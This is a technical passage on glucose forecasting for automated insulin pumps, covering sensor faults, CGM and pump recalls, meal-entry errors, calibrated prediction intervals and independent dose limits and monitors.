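Sensor readings jitter by a few mg/dL even when glucose is steady, and a forecast that relies on the trend magnifies the jitter. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, and a forecaster extends the line through the latest reading and the one 15 minutes earlier. Noise alone gives its forecasts an error with a standard deviation of 18 mg/dL at 30 minutes and 32 mg/dL at 60 minutes. Smoothing the readings reduces the jitter but adds delay.

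Lying on a sensor can squeeze the tissue around it and make the reading fall steeply while blood glucose stays the same. Suppose a sleeping person's glucose is 110 mg/dL and the reading drops to 60. The pump stops delivering insulin, and an alarm may wake the person, who then eats sugar they don't need. With the settings used in earlier sections, 15 g of carbohydrate would raise their glucose by 75 mg/dL.

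The recovery can also be a problem. If the sleeper rolls over and the reading climbs back to 110 within 15 minutes, a straight-line forecast puts glucose at 210 half an hour later. A controller that combined this forecast with Control-IQ's 60% rule would give 1.2 units, enough to lower glucose by 60 mg/dL. Half an hour without basal insulin would offset only about 25 mg/dL of that drop.

When readings stop arriving, the forecast has to start from an old one. A 30-minute forecast based on a reading from 20 minutes ago is in effect a 50-minute forecast. In the simple model from the second section, that raises the error from about 20 to 32 mg/dL.

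Drift is a slow change in a sensor's error. If the error grows by 2 mg/dL a day, it changes by less than 0.1 mg/dL an hour, which is far too little for a forecaster to detect. After ten days, though, the sensor is off by 20 mg/dL. Other sensors are wrong from the start. The table shows how the original Control-IQ rules would respond to a sensor with a constant error of 60 mg/dL, assuming that the error shifts every forecast by the same amount.

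| What the pump does | Actual glucose ahead, accurate sensor | Sensor reads 60 too high | Sensor reads 60 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops basal insulin | Below 70 mg/dL | Below 10 mg/dL | Below 130 mg/dL |
| Keeps the programmed basal rate | 112.5 to 160 mg/dL | 52.5 to 100 mg/dL | 172.5 to 220 mg/dL |
| Gives a correction dose | Above 180 mg/dL | Above 120 mg/dL | Above 240 mg/dL |

If the sensor read too high, the pump would keep delivering basal insulin at an actual glucose of 55 mg/dL and give a correction dose at 125 mg/dL. If the sensor read too low, the pump would stop all basal insulin at an actual glucose of 125 mg/dL.

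Replanning every five minutes does not help, because each new reading contains the same error. Forecast scores do not reveal the error either, because researchers usually compare forecasts with later readings from the same sensor. A forecaster can therefore get an excellent score by predicting what a faulty sensor will show.

Researchers have also shown that deliberately altered sensor data can mislead glucose forecasters.

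### The FreeStyle Libre 3 recall

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give readings below actual glucose. The company traced the fault to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used. The FDA attributes the fault to a manufacturing problem that could let carbon build up in the sensor.

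At the time of the announcement, Abbott had received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the United States, and seven deaths, all in other countries. By 7 January 2026 the number of serious injuries had risen to 860, with no further deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. In February the agency put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. The figures include events that may be connected with the fault, so the sensor may not have caused all of them. Some injuries probably went unreported.

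The FDA's count does not separate people on closed loops from those who dose by hand. Someone who sees a false low reading may eat sugar or skip insulin, but they may also notice that they feel fine and check with a finger-stick test. A pump that relies on one sensor has no second measurement to check the reading against.

New Zealand health authorities launched a national response after severe events that included intensive-care admissions with ketoacidosis, according to *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* by Pinnacle Health, a health network there. The network warns that the CamAPS system on Ypso pumps can reduce insulin in response to falsely low sensor readings. Glucose and ketones, the acids that build up without insulin, can then become very high while the sensor still shows low glucose. Some people in Luxembourg also used the recalled sensors with CamAPS FX, according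 to the Pharmacy and Medicines Division's *Safety notice*.

Medsafe, New Zealand's regulator, told health professionals in *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) that they did not need to contact patients, who would have received a message in the app. The later national response involved contacting about 1,800 users, because some had apparently not received or understood the earlier warnings. Pinnacle Health adds that suppliers had probably sent out some faulty sensors after the recall.

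*Connected devices lead Medsafe to rethink safety alerts* (McBeth, 2026) reports that Medsafe has only three people overseeing all medical devices already on the New Zealand market. Chris James, the agency's head, asked a conference in June how many people would dismiss an app alert without reading it.

### False highs and the recalls of 2026

Abbott has also recalled Libre 3 sensors for the opposite fault, which could make them read too high. In July 2024 it withdrew three lots after two reported injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*. FDA (2024) explains that a false high can lead a user to take too much correction insulin and can hide the low that follows. In September 2025 Abbott warned Swedish customers that some Libre 3 Plus sensors might give false highs (*Viktigt säkerhetsmeddelande till marknaden*, 2025).

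The fault behind the 2024 recall led to far fewer reported injuries than the false lows, but the recall also covered far fewer sensors. The injury totals therefore cannot show which fault is more dangerous per sensor.

Dexcom recalled its G7 system twice in 2026, both times in FDA's middle category, Class II. The first recall, dated 14 April in FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026), involved an app defect that could delay new readings and then replay old ones when the user opened the app. The second, in May, followed the theft of two lots of sensors that Dexcom had sent for destruction. A distributor sold the stolen sensors to pharmacies. One lot had not been properly sterilised, and the other had a higher risk of missing or inaccurate readings, according to the FDA record. App data showed that people in the United States and more than 20 other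 countries or territories had started using sensors from the second lot.

A fault in the phone app does not always affect the pump. According to the FDA, in a 2025 G7 recall, the app could freeze on an old reading while the pump kept receiving current ones directly from the transmitter. Automated dosing continued, but a user who trusted the phone could have taken a manual dose for the wrong glucose level.

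Pumps have their own sensors, which can also fail. In November 2026, Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reported a recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could falsely detect a blockage. The pump then stops delivering insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery, which someone asleep may not do for hours. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. That is more injuries than in the Libre 3 recall, and better glucose forecasting would not have prevented the fault.

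### What a wrong meal entry does to the forecast

A closed loop can receive perfect sensor data and still make a bad forecast because it doesn't know what the user has eaten.

Suppose glucose is 120 mg/dL at noon, when the user starts a meal. Each gram of carbohydrate raises glucose by 5 mg/dL, one unit of insulin covers 10 g, and the food enters the blood evenly over three hours. The insulin follows the action curve from the first section. The last column shows where glucose would end up if neither the pump nor the user did anything more.

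| Meal and announcement | Meal dose | Forecast for 13:00 | Actual glucose at 13:00 | Eventual glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 g, announced as 60 g | 6 units | 167 mg/dL | 167 mg/dL | 120 mg/dL |
| 60 g, not announced | None | 120 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL | 420 mg/dL |
| 60 g, announced as 40 g | 4 units | 151 mg/dL | 185 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL |
| 40 g, announced as 60 g | 6 units | 167 mg/dL | 134 mg/dL | 20 mg/dL |

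The unannounced meal produces the largest forecast error, but the case in the last row is the most dangerous. At 13:00 glucose is 134 mg/dL, which looks fine. At 15:00 it is still about 120 mg/dL, but the food has all been absorbed and 2 units of insulin have yet to act, enough to lower glucose by another 100 mg/dL. A controller that tracks insulin on board should cut basal insulin before 15:00, although at a basal rate of 1 unit an hour it would need two hours to withhold 2 units.

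After an unannounced meal, the forecast improves only slowly. With a ten-minute sensor delay, the reading at 12:30 is 153 mg/dL. From that reading, the second section's simple model forecasts 184 mg/dL for 13:30, but without extra insulin, actual glucose would be 270 mg/dL. In the model, the rise fades, as most rises do, but this one continues because the user is still digesting the meal.

Under Control-IQ's published rules, the same model would trigger the first automatic correction at about 12:35, giving 0.9 units for a meal that needs 6. A developer could train the forecaster to treat any steep rise as a meal, but it would then also react to the false rise that occurs when someone rolls off their sensor.

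### MiniMed Vivera

The first human trial of MiniMed Vivera, a newer algorithm than the one in the 780G, measured how much glucose control people lose when they stop announcing meals (summarised in Bellini, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). Twenty-four adults with type 1 diabetes went through three consecutive three-week phases.

| Phase | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|
| Announced every meal | 82.3% |
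| Announced no meals | 73.8% |
| Announced meals when they chose | 76.7% |

Without meal announcements, participants spent about two fewer hours a day in range, but their average time in range was still above the recommended 70%. Time below 54 mg/dL was 0.2% to 0.3% in every phase, and there were no serious adverse events related to the device.

This result is encouraging for people who often forget or skip announcements. But the participants' diabetes was already well controlled, with about 83% of their time in range on the 780G before the trial. Announcing every meal therefore gave them no better control than the 780G had, and the trial can't show how Vivera would work for people whose glucose is usually high. The phases also ran one after another, so changes in diet or growing familiarity with the system may explain part of the difference.

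The trial was far too small to establish safety. Three weeks without meal announcements for 24 people is about 1.4 years of use. At the rate of severe lows that McGill and colleagues cite for type 1 diabetes, a group this size would average about half an episode in that time. The trial could therefore easily have seen none even if the system did nothing to reduce the risk.

### Exercise and illness

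Exercise makes glucose harder to forecast, though the increase in average error is modest. In *A data-driven personalized approach to predict blood glucose levels in type-1 diabetes*, Neumann, Zghal and colleagues (2025) trained several models on four weeks of records from each of 79 adults in T1DEXI, the exercise study mentioned earlier. They used the best model for each person, so unless they chose it before testing, the errors look smaller than a device could achieve. The mean 30-minute error was 17.7 mg/dL overall.

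| Type of exercise | Error during exercise | Error in the next two hours | Error in the next four hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerobic | 21.3 mg/dL | 20.1 mg/dL | 19.4 mg/dL |
| Resistance | 16.5 mg/dL | 19.5 mg/dL | 18.9 mg/dL |
| Interval | 18.5 mg/dL | 20.6 mg/dL | 19.8 mg/dL |

The error was slightly below the overall average during resistance training and rose only afterwards. A test that covered just the workout would have missed the increase.

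Differences between people were much larger. The overall error was 10.5 mg/dL for the most predictable person and 32.3 mg/dL for the least, and the team found no simple explanation for the difference. No single model was best for everyone.

The type of exercise also affects glucose. Neumann and colleagues describe a study of six adults in which aerobic sessions mostly caused lows and anaerobic sessions caused highs. In a much larger study of 8,827 sessions, the risk of a low was higher during everyday activity such as walking or physical labour than during structured workouts. People are probably also less likely to tell a pump about a walk than about a gym session.

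Neumann and colleagues cite another study in which exercise led to more low glucose that night, especially after intense workouts. A 30-minute forecast made during the day cannot predict these lows, so its average error understates the difficulty for a controller whose evening doses will still be acting at bedtime.

Illness often raises the need for insulin. If a fever raises a person's basal need from 1 unit an hour to 1.5, each hour at the usual rate leaves them half a unit short, which eventually raises glucose by 25 mg/dL. Vomiting after a meal dose can lower glucose, because the insulin is still acting but much of the food is gone. T1DEXI followed adults for four weeks and its paediatric counterpart followed young people for ten days, so many of these records may include no days of illness.

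### Training on adults to forecast for adolescents

*MetaboNet-Bench* found larger errors in people under 20, and researchers have less training data from this age group. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* tests whether transfer learning from adults' records can make up for the shortage. The team first trained a network on 380 adult pump users, then on a group of 84 pump users aged 12 to 17, leaving out the person whose glucose it would forecast. Finally, they adjusted the network using the first 70% of that person's records and tested it on the last 20%, or about two days.

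Starting with adult data gave the best results, with a mean 30-minute error of 19.6 mg/dL, while training on one adolescent's records alone worked poorly. The error was 20.1 mg/dL for closed-loop users and 18.2 mg/dL for people on ordinary pumps, a difference small enough to be due to chance given how much individuals varied.

The error-grid results suggest that the model missed most lows, although the team describes its forecasts as clinically safe. Among closed-loop users, an average of 1.98% of the 30-minute forecasts fell in the part of Clarke zone D that covers missed lows. These users spent 2.35% of their time below 70 mg/dL over the whole study. If the test days were similar, the forecasts missed more than four in five low readings. Adult data seem to help a model predict an adolescent's usual glucose, but that does not make it a reliable low-glucose warning.

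### A different sensor, pump or treatment

A forecasting model learns the characteristics of the devices that recorded its training data as well as those of the people who wore them. If it was trained on data from a heavily smoothed sensor, it may rely strongly on small changes in slope. The same model would then make large forecast errors in response to jitter from a noisier sensor, even if both sensors had the same average accuracy. A sensor with a longer delay would also make glucose appear to respond to insulin later than the model predicts.

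Insulin records differ too. Someone who injects has no pump record and may take a single long-acting dose for the whole day. A model trained on pump records could treat a day with no recorded basal insulin as a pump failure.

The paediatric team also tested their method on young people who inject insulin and judged its accuracy and safety clinically acceptable. But the forecasts went only 30 minutes ahead, which is too short to show whether the model could guide their doses. Both this study and the one by Neumann and colleagues used only Dexcom G6 sensors, so neither shows what happens with a different type of sensor.

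Combining approved devices can also introduce software faults. In August 2025, Tandem began recalling certain versions of its Control-IQ+ software because a defect could make pumps paired with a Dexcom G7 deliver an unexpected automatic correction dose, according to FDA (2025). This was an ordinary programming error, but it shows that a pump and a sensor need to be tested together.

### When the controller changes

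A forecaster can go out of date when the controller changes, even if the person, pump and sensor stay the same. Its training data were recorded while a particular controller was responding to glucose, so its forecasts include the effect of that controller's usual doses.

Suppose the old controller gives the 1.08-unit correction from an earlier example whenever glucose is heading for 200 mg/dL. Four hours later, the insulin has lowered glucose by about 44 mg/dL, so the records show 156. A forecaster trained on those records, without the planned dose as an input, learns to predict 156. If a new controller uses this forecast to decide whether a correction is needed, it gives no insulin, and glucose stays at 200.

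Retraining on the new records does not solve the problem. The forecaster learns to predict 200, the controller starts giving corrections again, and the forecasts become too high. The same thing can happen with lows. If the old controller usually prevented them by cutting insulin early, the records contain few lows, and a new controller built from them may not cut insulin at all.

A forecaster avoids this problem if it takes the planned dose as an input and predicts the dose's effect correctly, because it can then forecast what will happen if the controller does nothing. The models in Namazi and Shakeri's experiment that reversed the effect of insulin could not do this.

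## Stating uncertainty and limiting the dose

A prediction interval shows how far glucose is likely to end up from the forecast value. If the forecast is 120 mg/dL and its 90% interval runs from 80 to 160, glucose should end up inside that range nine times out of ten. A controller can then give less insulin when the interval is wide. Because the interval can be wrong too, the pump also needs dose limits that don't depend on the forecast.

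### Quantiles and ensembles

The most direct way to get an interval is to train a model to forecast quantiles. The 10% quantile is the level that glucose has a 10% chance of falling below. To learn it, the model minimises an error that weights each mg/dL too high nine times as heavily as each mg/dL too low. In the earlier example of 100 similar moments, 30 of which ended at 55 mg/dL, the 10% quantile is 55, far below the mean of 86.5. The range from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile is a 90% interval.

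An ensemble is a group of separately trained models, and the spread of their forecasts indicates uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread from one network by repeating the forecast with random parts of the network switched off. Both methods mainly measure how much forecasts differ between models. If a snack is missing from the models' inputs, they may all give the same wrong value.

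None of these methods guarantees that a 90% interval will contain 90% of results. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025), a study of brain measurements, intervals from quantile regression, dropout and retraining on resampled data all contained fewer results than intended until conformal prediction corrected them.

### Conformal calibration step by step

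Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the forecaster's past errors. The steps below follow the simple version used in *Accelerometry-Derived Digital Biomarkers for Cardiometabolic Risk* (2026) and use invented glucose errors.

1. Collect 19 past forecasts that played no part in training and list the size of each error in order. In mg/dL, they are 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 21, 24, 27, 30, 34, 41 and 58.
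2. Multiply the desired coverage by the number of errors plus one, and round up if necessary. For 90% coverage, 0.9 × 20 = 18.
3. Take the 18th smallest error, which is 41 mg/dL.
4. Add and subtract it from each new forecast. A forecast of 120 mg/dL gets an interval from 79 to 161.

The extra one in step 2 counts the new forecast's error, bringing the total to 20. If the 20 errors are equally likely to fall in any order, a condition called exchangeability, the new one has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, and therefore no larger than 41. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution and works even with a poor forecaster, though the intervals will be wide.

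An interval of ±41 mg/dL is probably too wide on a quiet night and too narrow after dinner. *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) lets the width vary by starting from quantile forecasts. It measures how far each past result fell outside its forecast range, counting the distance as negative if the result was inside. It then ranks these distances and moves both ends of the new forecast range outward by the distance at a chosen rank. If the forecast range is 90 to 140 mg/dL and that distance is 6, the corrected range is 84 to 146.

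### Poor coverage during lows and after meals

The guarantee applies to the average over all forecasts. In this hypothetical example, overall coverage is 90%:

| Situation | Share of forecasts | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose ends below 70 mg/dL | 3% | 40% |
| After a meal, without a low | 20% | 75% |
| All other times | 77% | 96% |

*Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression* (2023) warns that a prediction interval with correct average coverage can be arbitrarily inaccurate in a particular case, and that coverage is likely to fail where training examples are few. Low glucose readings are an obvious example because they are rare.

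Some loss of coverage during lows is unavoidable. Even a perfect 90% interval leaves out the most extreme 10% of results, and unexpected lows are among them. A fairer test measures coverage in situations known when the model makes the forecast, such as a current reading below 100 mg/dL or a bolus in the past hour. A developer can also calibrate separately for each situation, but this takes more data. A 90% interval needs at least nine past errors from each situation, and a 99% interval needs at least 99.

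Glucose forecasts also violate exchangeability. A pump that forecasts an hour ahead every five minutes makes 288 forecasts a day, but only 24 of them can cover separate hours. Overlapping forecasts tend to share errors, so a week's 2,016 forecasts provide far less evidence than 2,016 independent ones would. Misses also come in clusters. Prediction intervals could miss every reading on one day in ten and still achieve 90% coverage.

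Changes in behaviour weaken the guarantee further. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL, an interval of ±41 mg/dL covers 90% of results. If illness makes the errors 50% larger, the same interval covers only 73%. *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same problem in power forecasting, where a single correction for all conditions can make intervals too narrow at some times and too wide at others.

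Some conformal methods adjust the width of their prediction intervals as new results arrive. In *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025), two such methods reached 90% coverage on simulated systems, though one began with very wide intervals. If the interval widens only after a pump user has an unexpected low, the change comes too late to help with that low.

### Measured intervals at 30 and 60 minutes

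The errors in *MetaboNet-Bench* give a rough idea of how wide a calibrated interval should be. If errors are normally distributed, the best models in that benchmark would need 90% intervals about 66 mg/dL wide at 30 minutes and 109 mg/dL wide at 60 minutes. For a 60-minute forecast of 120 mg/dL, the interval would run from 66 to 174 mg/dL, which spans low glucose to nearly high glucose. Under the same assumption, the four-hour error of 47 mg/dL cited earlier implies a width of about 155 mg/dL.

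In *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes*, Tan and McBeth (2026) used records from 25 people with type 1 diabetes to compare dropout with evidential regression, in which a network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for each forecast. The dropout intervals were overconfident, containing fewer glucose readings than they should have. For 30-minute forecasts from a transformer, the share of readings inside the intervals differed from the stated share by an average of 9 percentage points with dropout and 3 with evidential regression. The evidential model was also much better at showing which forecasts were likely to be wrong. Its stated uncertainty had a correlation of 0.68 with actual error, compared with 0.23 for dropout.

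Calibration was about as good at 60 minutes as at 30. In one example, the forecast stayed above 70 mg/dL while actual glucose fell below it, but the uncertainty band extended below 70 and could have triggered an alarm. The evidential models detected about 94% of lows at 30 minutes and 90% at 60. However, the calibration figures combine all glucose levels, so they do not show how reliable the intervals were near a low. The same 25 people supplied the training and test records, so the intervals may be less reliable for new users.

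### The Kaunas intervals

Maqsood, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) report much narrower intervals in *Trustworthy Glucose Forecasting with Physiology-Constrained Neural Dynamics*. They combined a neural forecaster with a penalty for implausible responses to food and insulin, a conformal layer, and a final correction trained to reduce the worst errors near lows. The system passes the decision to a person when the interval extends below 70 mg/dL or is unusually wide.

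| Dataset and horizon | RMSE | Coverage | Average width | Forecasts deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OhioT1DM, 30 minutes | 8.5 mg/dL | 91.0% | 17.9 mg/dL | 5.1% |
| OhioT1DM, 60 minutes | 9.1 mg/dL | 90.5% | 19.0 mg/dL | 5.6% |
| BrisT1D, 30 minutes | 8.7 mg/dL | 91.5% | 18.4 mg/dL | 5.3% |
| BrisT1D, 60 minutes | 9.8 mg/dL | 90.9% | 19.8 mg/dL | 5.9% |

Maqsood and colleagues report that coverage stayed near 90% across glucose ranges and during both day and night, and fell by about 2 percentage points when they removed 30% of the sensor readings. On OhioT1DM, alarms based on the 60-minute interval detected 91% of lows with an average lead time of 19 minutes, and 78% of the alarms were correct. None of the test users' data were used to train the model, but only four of these users came from BrisT1D, a dataset of young adults in the United Kingdom.

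There are good reasons to doubt these numbers. The error on OhioT1DM grew by only 7% between 30 and 60 minutes, but the best model's error in *MetaboNet-Bench* grew by 66%. Without the final correction, the 60-minute error was 23.0 mg/dL. Maqsood and colleagues describe the correction as small, but it removed more than half of that error using no new information about the user.

The effect of the conformal layer is even harder to explain. Such a layer puts an interval around a forecast without changing the forecast, so removing it should leave the RMSE unchanged. But the 60-minute RMSE on OhioT1DM rises from 9.1 to 21.0 mg/dL when the layer is removed. Leaving the deferred forecasts out of the score cannot account for this, because those few forecasts would have to be wrong by about 170 mg/dL on average to explain the change in average absolute error.

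The interval widths are also hard to reconcile with the errors. The version without the final correction had intervals averaging 24.5 mg/dL wide and a reported coverage of 88%. If its errors were normally distributed with an RMSE of 23 mg/dL, intervals of that width would cover about 41% of results. Varying the width could raise coverage, but probably not to 88%.

Maqsood and colleagues use conformal risk control, which widens intervals until a chosen kind of harmful error is rare enough. It works only if that error becomes less common as the intervals widen. A suitable choice would be a low that the interval fails to reach. But their example formula also counts any interval that extends below 70 mg/dL as a failure. Every actual low therefore counts as a failure whatever the interval, and widening the intervals can only add failures. Their code may use a different definition.

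Errors could be unusually small if future glucose values leaked into the forecasts, although Maqsood and colleagues state that the correction uses only data available at the time. They also acknowledge that glucose records violate exchangeability, and they treat the coverage of their intervals as a test result rather than a guarantee. Another team needs to reproduce the results before anyone relies on intervals this narrow for dosing.

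### When a model feeds on its own forecasts

Stepwise forecasting makes intervals harder to get right, because the uncertainty at each step depends on the uncertainty at the step before. In *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Risk-Aware Time Series Forecasting with Soft Tokens*, Namazi, Dolatpour Fathkouhi and Shakeri (2025) try to reduce what they call exposure bias, the mismatch between training a model on real readings and having it forecast from its own predictions.

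The SoTra model divides the glucose range into bins and gives a probability for each. It then passes all the probabilities on to the next step instead of choosing one value. In training, the model first learns to predict the next reading from real data. In a second stage, it produces whole forecasts from its own outputs and is corrected over the full horizon.

The table gives the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the actual result. Lower scores are better, and for a single-value forecast the score equals the absolute error. Each figure is an average over horizons of 30 minutes, one hour, two hours and four hours.

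| Trial | SoTra, both stages | SoTra, first stage only | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLP3, adolescents and adults | 15.8 | 29.5 | 17.1 |
| PEDAP, young children | 17.9 | 41.5 | 19.3 |

The second stage made a large difference, especially in young children. Part of that difference may come from how Namazi and colleagues ran the first-stage version. At each step it drew five values and passed on only their median, which discards most of the uncertainty. SoTra's advantage over Chronos, a pretrained general model, was much smaller.

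SoTra can also use its probabilities to choose the single forecast with the lowest expected clinical risk. For four-hour forecasts in DCLP3, this reduced the share of forecasts in Clarke zone D, which contains dangerous missed lows and highs, from 5.7% to 2.9%. But the share in zone E, where the forecast is high and glucose is actually low or the reverse, rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. The total risk score still fell because, under the weights the team had chosen, the improvement in zone D outweighed the increase in zone E. Without the second training stage, choosing forecasts this way did not reduce the risk score, because the probabilities were poor.

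### Dosing against the lower end

A controller can use the lower end of a forecast interval to decide how much insulin is safe. In the earlier example, the forecast was 200 mg/dL, the target 110, the correction factor 50 and the four-hour error 47 mg/dL. If errors are normally distributed, glucose has a 10% chance of ending below 140 without a correction. With 140 as the lower end, the controller could choose the largest dose that keeps the lower end from falling below 70, or it could treat 140 as the forecast and aim for 110.

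| Rule | Dose | Glucose if the forecast is right | Chance of ending below 70 | Chance of ending above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the forecast to 110 | 1.8 units | 110 mg/dL | 20% | 7% |
| Keep the lower end at 70 | 1.4 units | 130 mg/dL | 10% | 14% |
| Bring the lower end to 110 | 0.6 units | 170 mg/dL | 2% | 42% |

The most cautious rule prevents most of the lows but leaves glucose too high about two times in five. Later doses can make up some of the difference. But for a forecast of 200 mg/dL, this rule would give no correction if the standard deviation of the error rose above 70 mg/dL, because the lower end of the forecast range would fall below 110 mg/dL.

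*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) describes an MPC controller designed on this principle. Separate networks forecast the mean, a lower quantile and an upper quantile. The controller steers the mean towards the target while keeping the quantiles within safe limits. If the interval between the quantiles is very wide, no dose can satisfy both limits, so the controller needs a rule for that case.

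A forecaster that wrongly predicts that insulin raises glucose may still have excellent interval coverage on past records. When the controller evaluates a larger dose, both ends of the interval will move up instead of down, and the higher lower end will make an overdose look safer.

### Limits that do not depend on the forecast

Simple limits can restrict the harm when the forecast and its interval are both wrong. Each has its own weakness.

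| Limit | What it does | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on delivery rate | Slows the build-up of insulin | An error that lasts for hours |
| Cap on insulin on board | Limits the total still to act | A wrong insulin-action curve or a missing dose record |
| Suspension at a low reading | Stops further delivery | A sensor that reads too high, or insulin already delivered |
| Plausibility check | Rejects impossible readings or sudden jumps | A constant error or slow drift |
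| Fallback to preset delivery | Stops automatic increases when data are missing | Wrong readings that keep arriving, or an outdated preset rate |

A cap on the delivery rate is not enough by itself. On the action curve used in earlier sections, if a pump keeps running at 3 units an hour above the basal rate, the extra insulin on board builds up towards 7.9 units. At a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, that could lower glucose by almost 400 mg/dL. A 2-unit cap on the extra insulin on board would limit the fall to 100 mg/dL. But if someone ate 60 g of carbohydrate without announcing it, the same cap would allow only 2 of the 6 units needed at first, and the pump could deliver the rest only as the earlier insulin acted.

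A plausibility check can treat rises and falls differently. If a reading suddenly drops, the pump can stop insulin at once, since a short unnecessary pause does little harm. If the reading suddenly climbs, the pump can wait for one or two more readings before giving a correction. Waiting would help with the false rise after someone rolls off a sensor, but it would also delay insulin for a real meal. The check would not catch a sensor that always reads 60 mg/dL too high.

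According to the FDA's summary for the original Omnipod 5 algorithm, the system enters a limited mode when it has received no sensor data for 20 minutes or while a new sensor is warming up. In this mode, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal rate. Full automatic delivery resumes when a valid reading arrives.

The 20-minute wait limits the harm an outdated reading can cause. For the user described earlier, whose basal rate is 1 unit per hour and whose maximum is 4.2 units per hour, 20 minutes at the maximum would deliver only about 1.1 extra units. With that person's correction factor of 30 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would lower glucose by about 32 mg/dL.

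Limited mode does not protect against sensor readings that are wrong but keep arriving. The FDA warns people who take hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some cancers, not to use the algorithm. The drug can make the sensor read too high, and the pump may then deliver enough insulin to cause severe low blood glucose.

### A learned controller and a learned safety check

Another design puts a second algorithm between the controller and the pump. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, combined a controller trained by reinforcement learning with an MPC check. The check begins once a learned forecaster's error has dropped below 15 mg/dL:

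1. The controller proposes doses, and the forecaster predicts glucose after each one.
2. The system simulates 30 possible sequences, each covering six five-minute steps.
3. It rejects any sequence with a forecast below a safety limit. The paper gives this limit as 54 mg/dL in some places and 70 in another.
4. It gives the first dose of the best remaining sequence, and the controller learns to imitate that choice.
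5. If every sequence fails, a simple formula adjusts the controller's proposed dose.

The team tested the design on virtual adults and children and compared it with a standard basal and bolus plan. The standard plan received meal announcements 20 minutes in advance, while the learned controllers received none.

| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Learned controller alone | With the MPC check | Standard plan |
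|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 70.0% | 72.5% | 69.9% |
| Children | 53.2% | 55.2% | 66.5% |

In adults, the check raised time in range slightly, but time below 70 mg/dL did not fall (1.6% with the check and 1.4% without). The children spent less time with low glucose than on the standard plan, but far more time with high glucose. Huang and colleagues suspect that the forecaster is less accurate for children because their glucose changes in more complex ways.

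The check depends on the forecaster. If the forecaster underestimates the effect of insulin, the check will approve doses that are too large, and the controller will learn to copy them. The forecaster is also trained on doses that the controller chose, so its training data may include few of the unusual doses that most need checking.

The check also covers only the next 30 minutes, by which time just 6% of a dose has acted. With a correction factor of 50 mg/dL per unit, a 5-unit overdose would lower glucose by about 15 mg/dL in that time, but could eventually lower it by 250 mg/dL. If glucose were steady at 120 mg/dL before the dose, even an accurate 30-minute forecast would be 105 mg/dL, so the dose would pass the check.

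The final formula provides only weak protection. During the day, it multiplies the proposed dose by

(glucose ÷ 112.5) × (glucose ÷ previous glucose)².

If glucose has just fallen from 105 to 100 mg/dL, the formula gives 0.81, so a dose that failed the safety check is cut by only 19%. If glucose has risen from 240 to 250, the formula gives 2.4 and more than doubles the dose. It uses only the last two readings and does not account for insulin on board. It sets the dose to zero below 54 mg/dL, but by then the excess insulin is already under the skin. The maximum delivery rate is 5 units a minute, or 25 units in one five-minute step, which is far too high to serve as a safety cap.

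A second check can be much less effective if it shares the controller's errors. Suppose a controller proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions and a separate check misses one dangerous dose in 100. If their failures are independent, one decision in 100,000 leads to a dangerous dose. If both use the same forecaster and this makes the check miss half of the dangerous doses, the rate is one in 2,000.

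### Run-time monitors and formal verification

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks a device's behaviour against written rules while the device is in use. One rule might be that the controller must not increase insulin when glucose is below 80 mg/dL and falling. If a command breaks the rule, the monitor can block it or switch to a simpler controller.

In *Data-Driven Design of Context-Aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) wrote such rules in a formal language and adjusted their thresholds to individual virtual patients. They tested the resulting monitor by introducing faults into two simulated closed loops. It predicted hazards more accurately than the alternatives they compared it with, but its interventions prevented only 54% of the hazards.

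Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a rule holds in every case covered by a model. For example, a monitor could allow a dose only if

glucose − highest correction factor × (insulin on board + dose) ≥ 70.

Here insulin on board means insulin beyond the basal need. With glucose at 180 mg/dL and a highest correction factor of 60 mg/dL per unit, insulin on board plus the new dose cannot exceed 1.83 units. If 1.5 units are still active, the largest permitted dose is 0.33 units.

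Under this rule, the extra insulin cannot bring glucose below 70 mg/dL, whatever the forecaster predicts. This holds as long as the reading is correct, one unit never lowers glucose by more than 60 mg/dL, the dose record is complete and nothing else lowers glucose. If the sensor reads 180 mg/dL when glucose is actually 120, glucose could fall to 10 even if the dose follows the rule. Exercise could also lower glucose on its own and make one unit of insulin lower it by more than 60 mg/dL.

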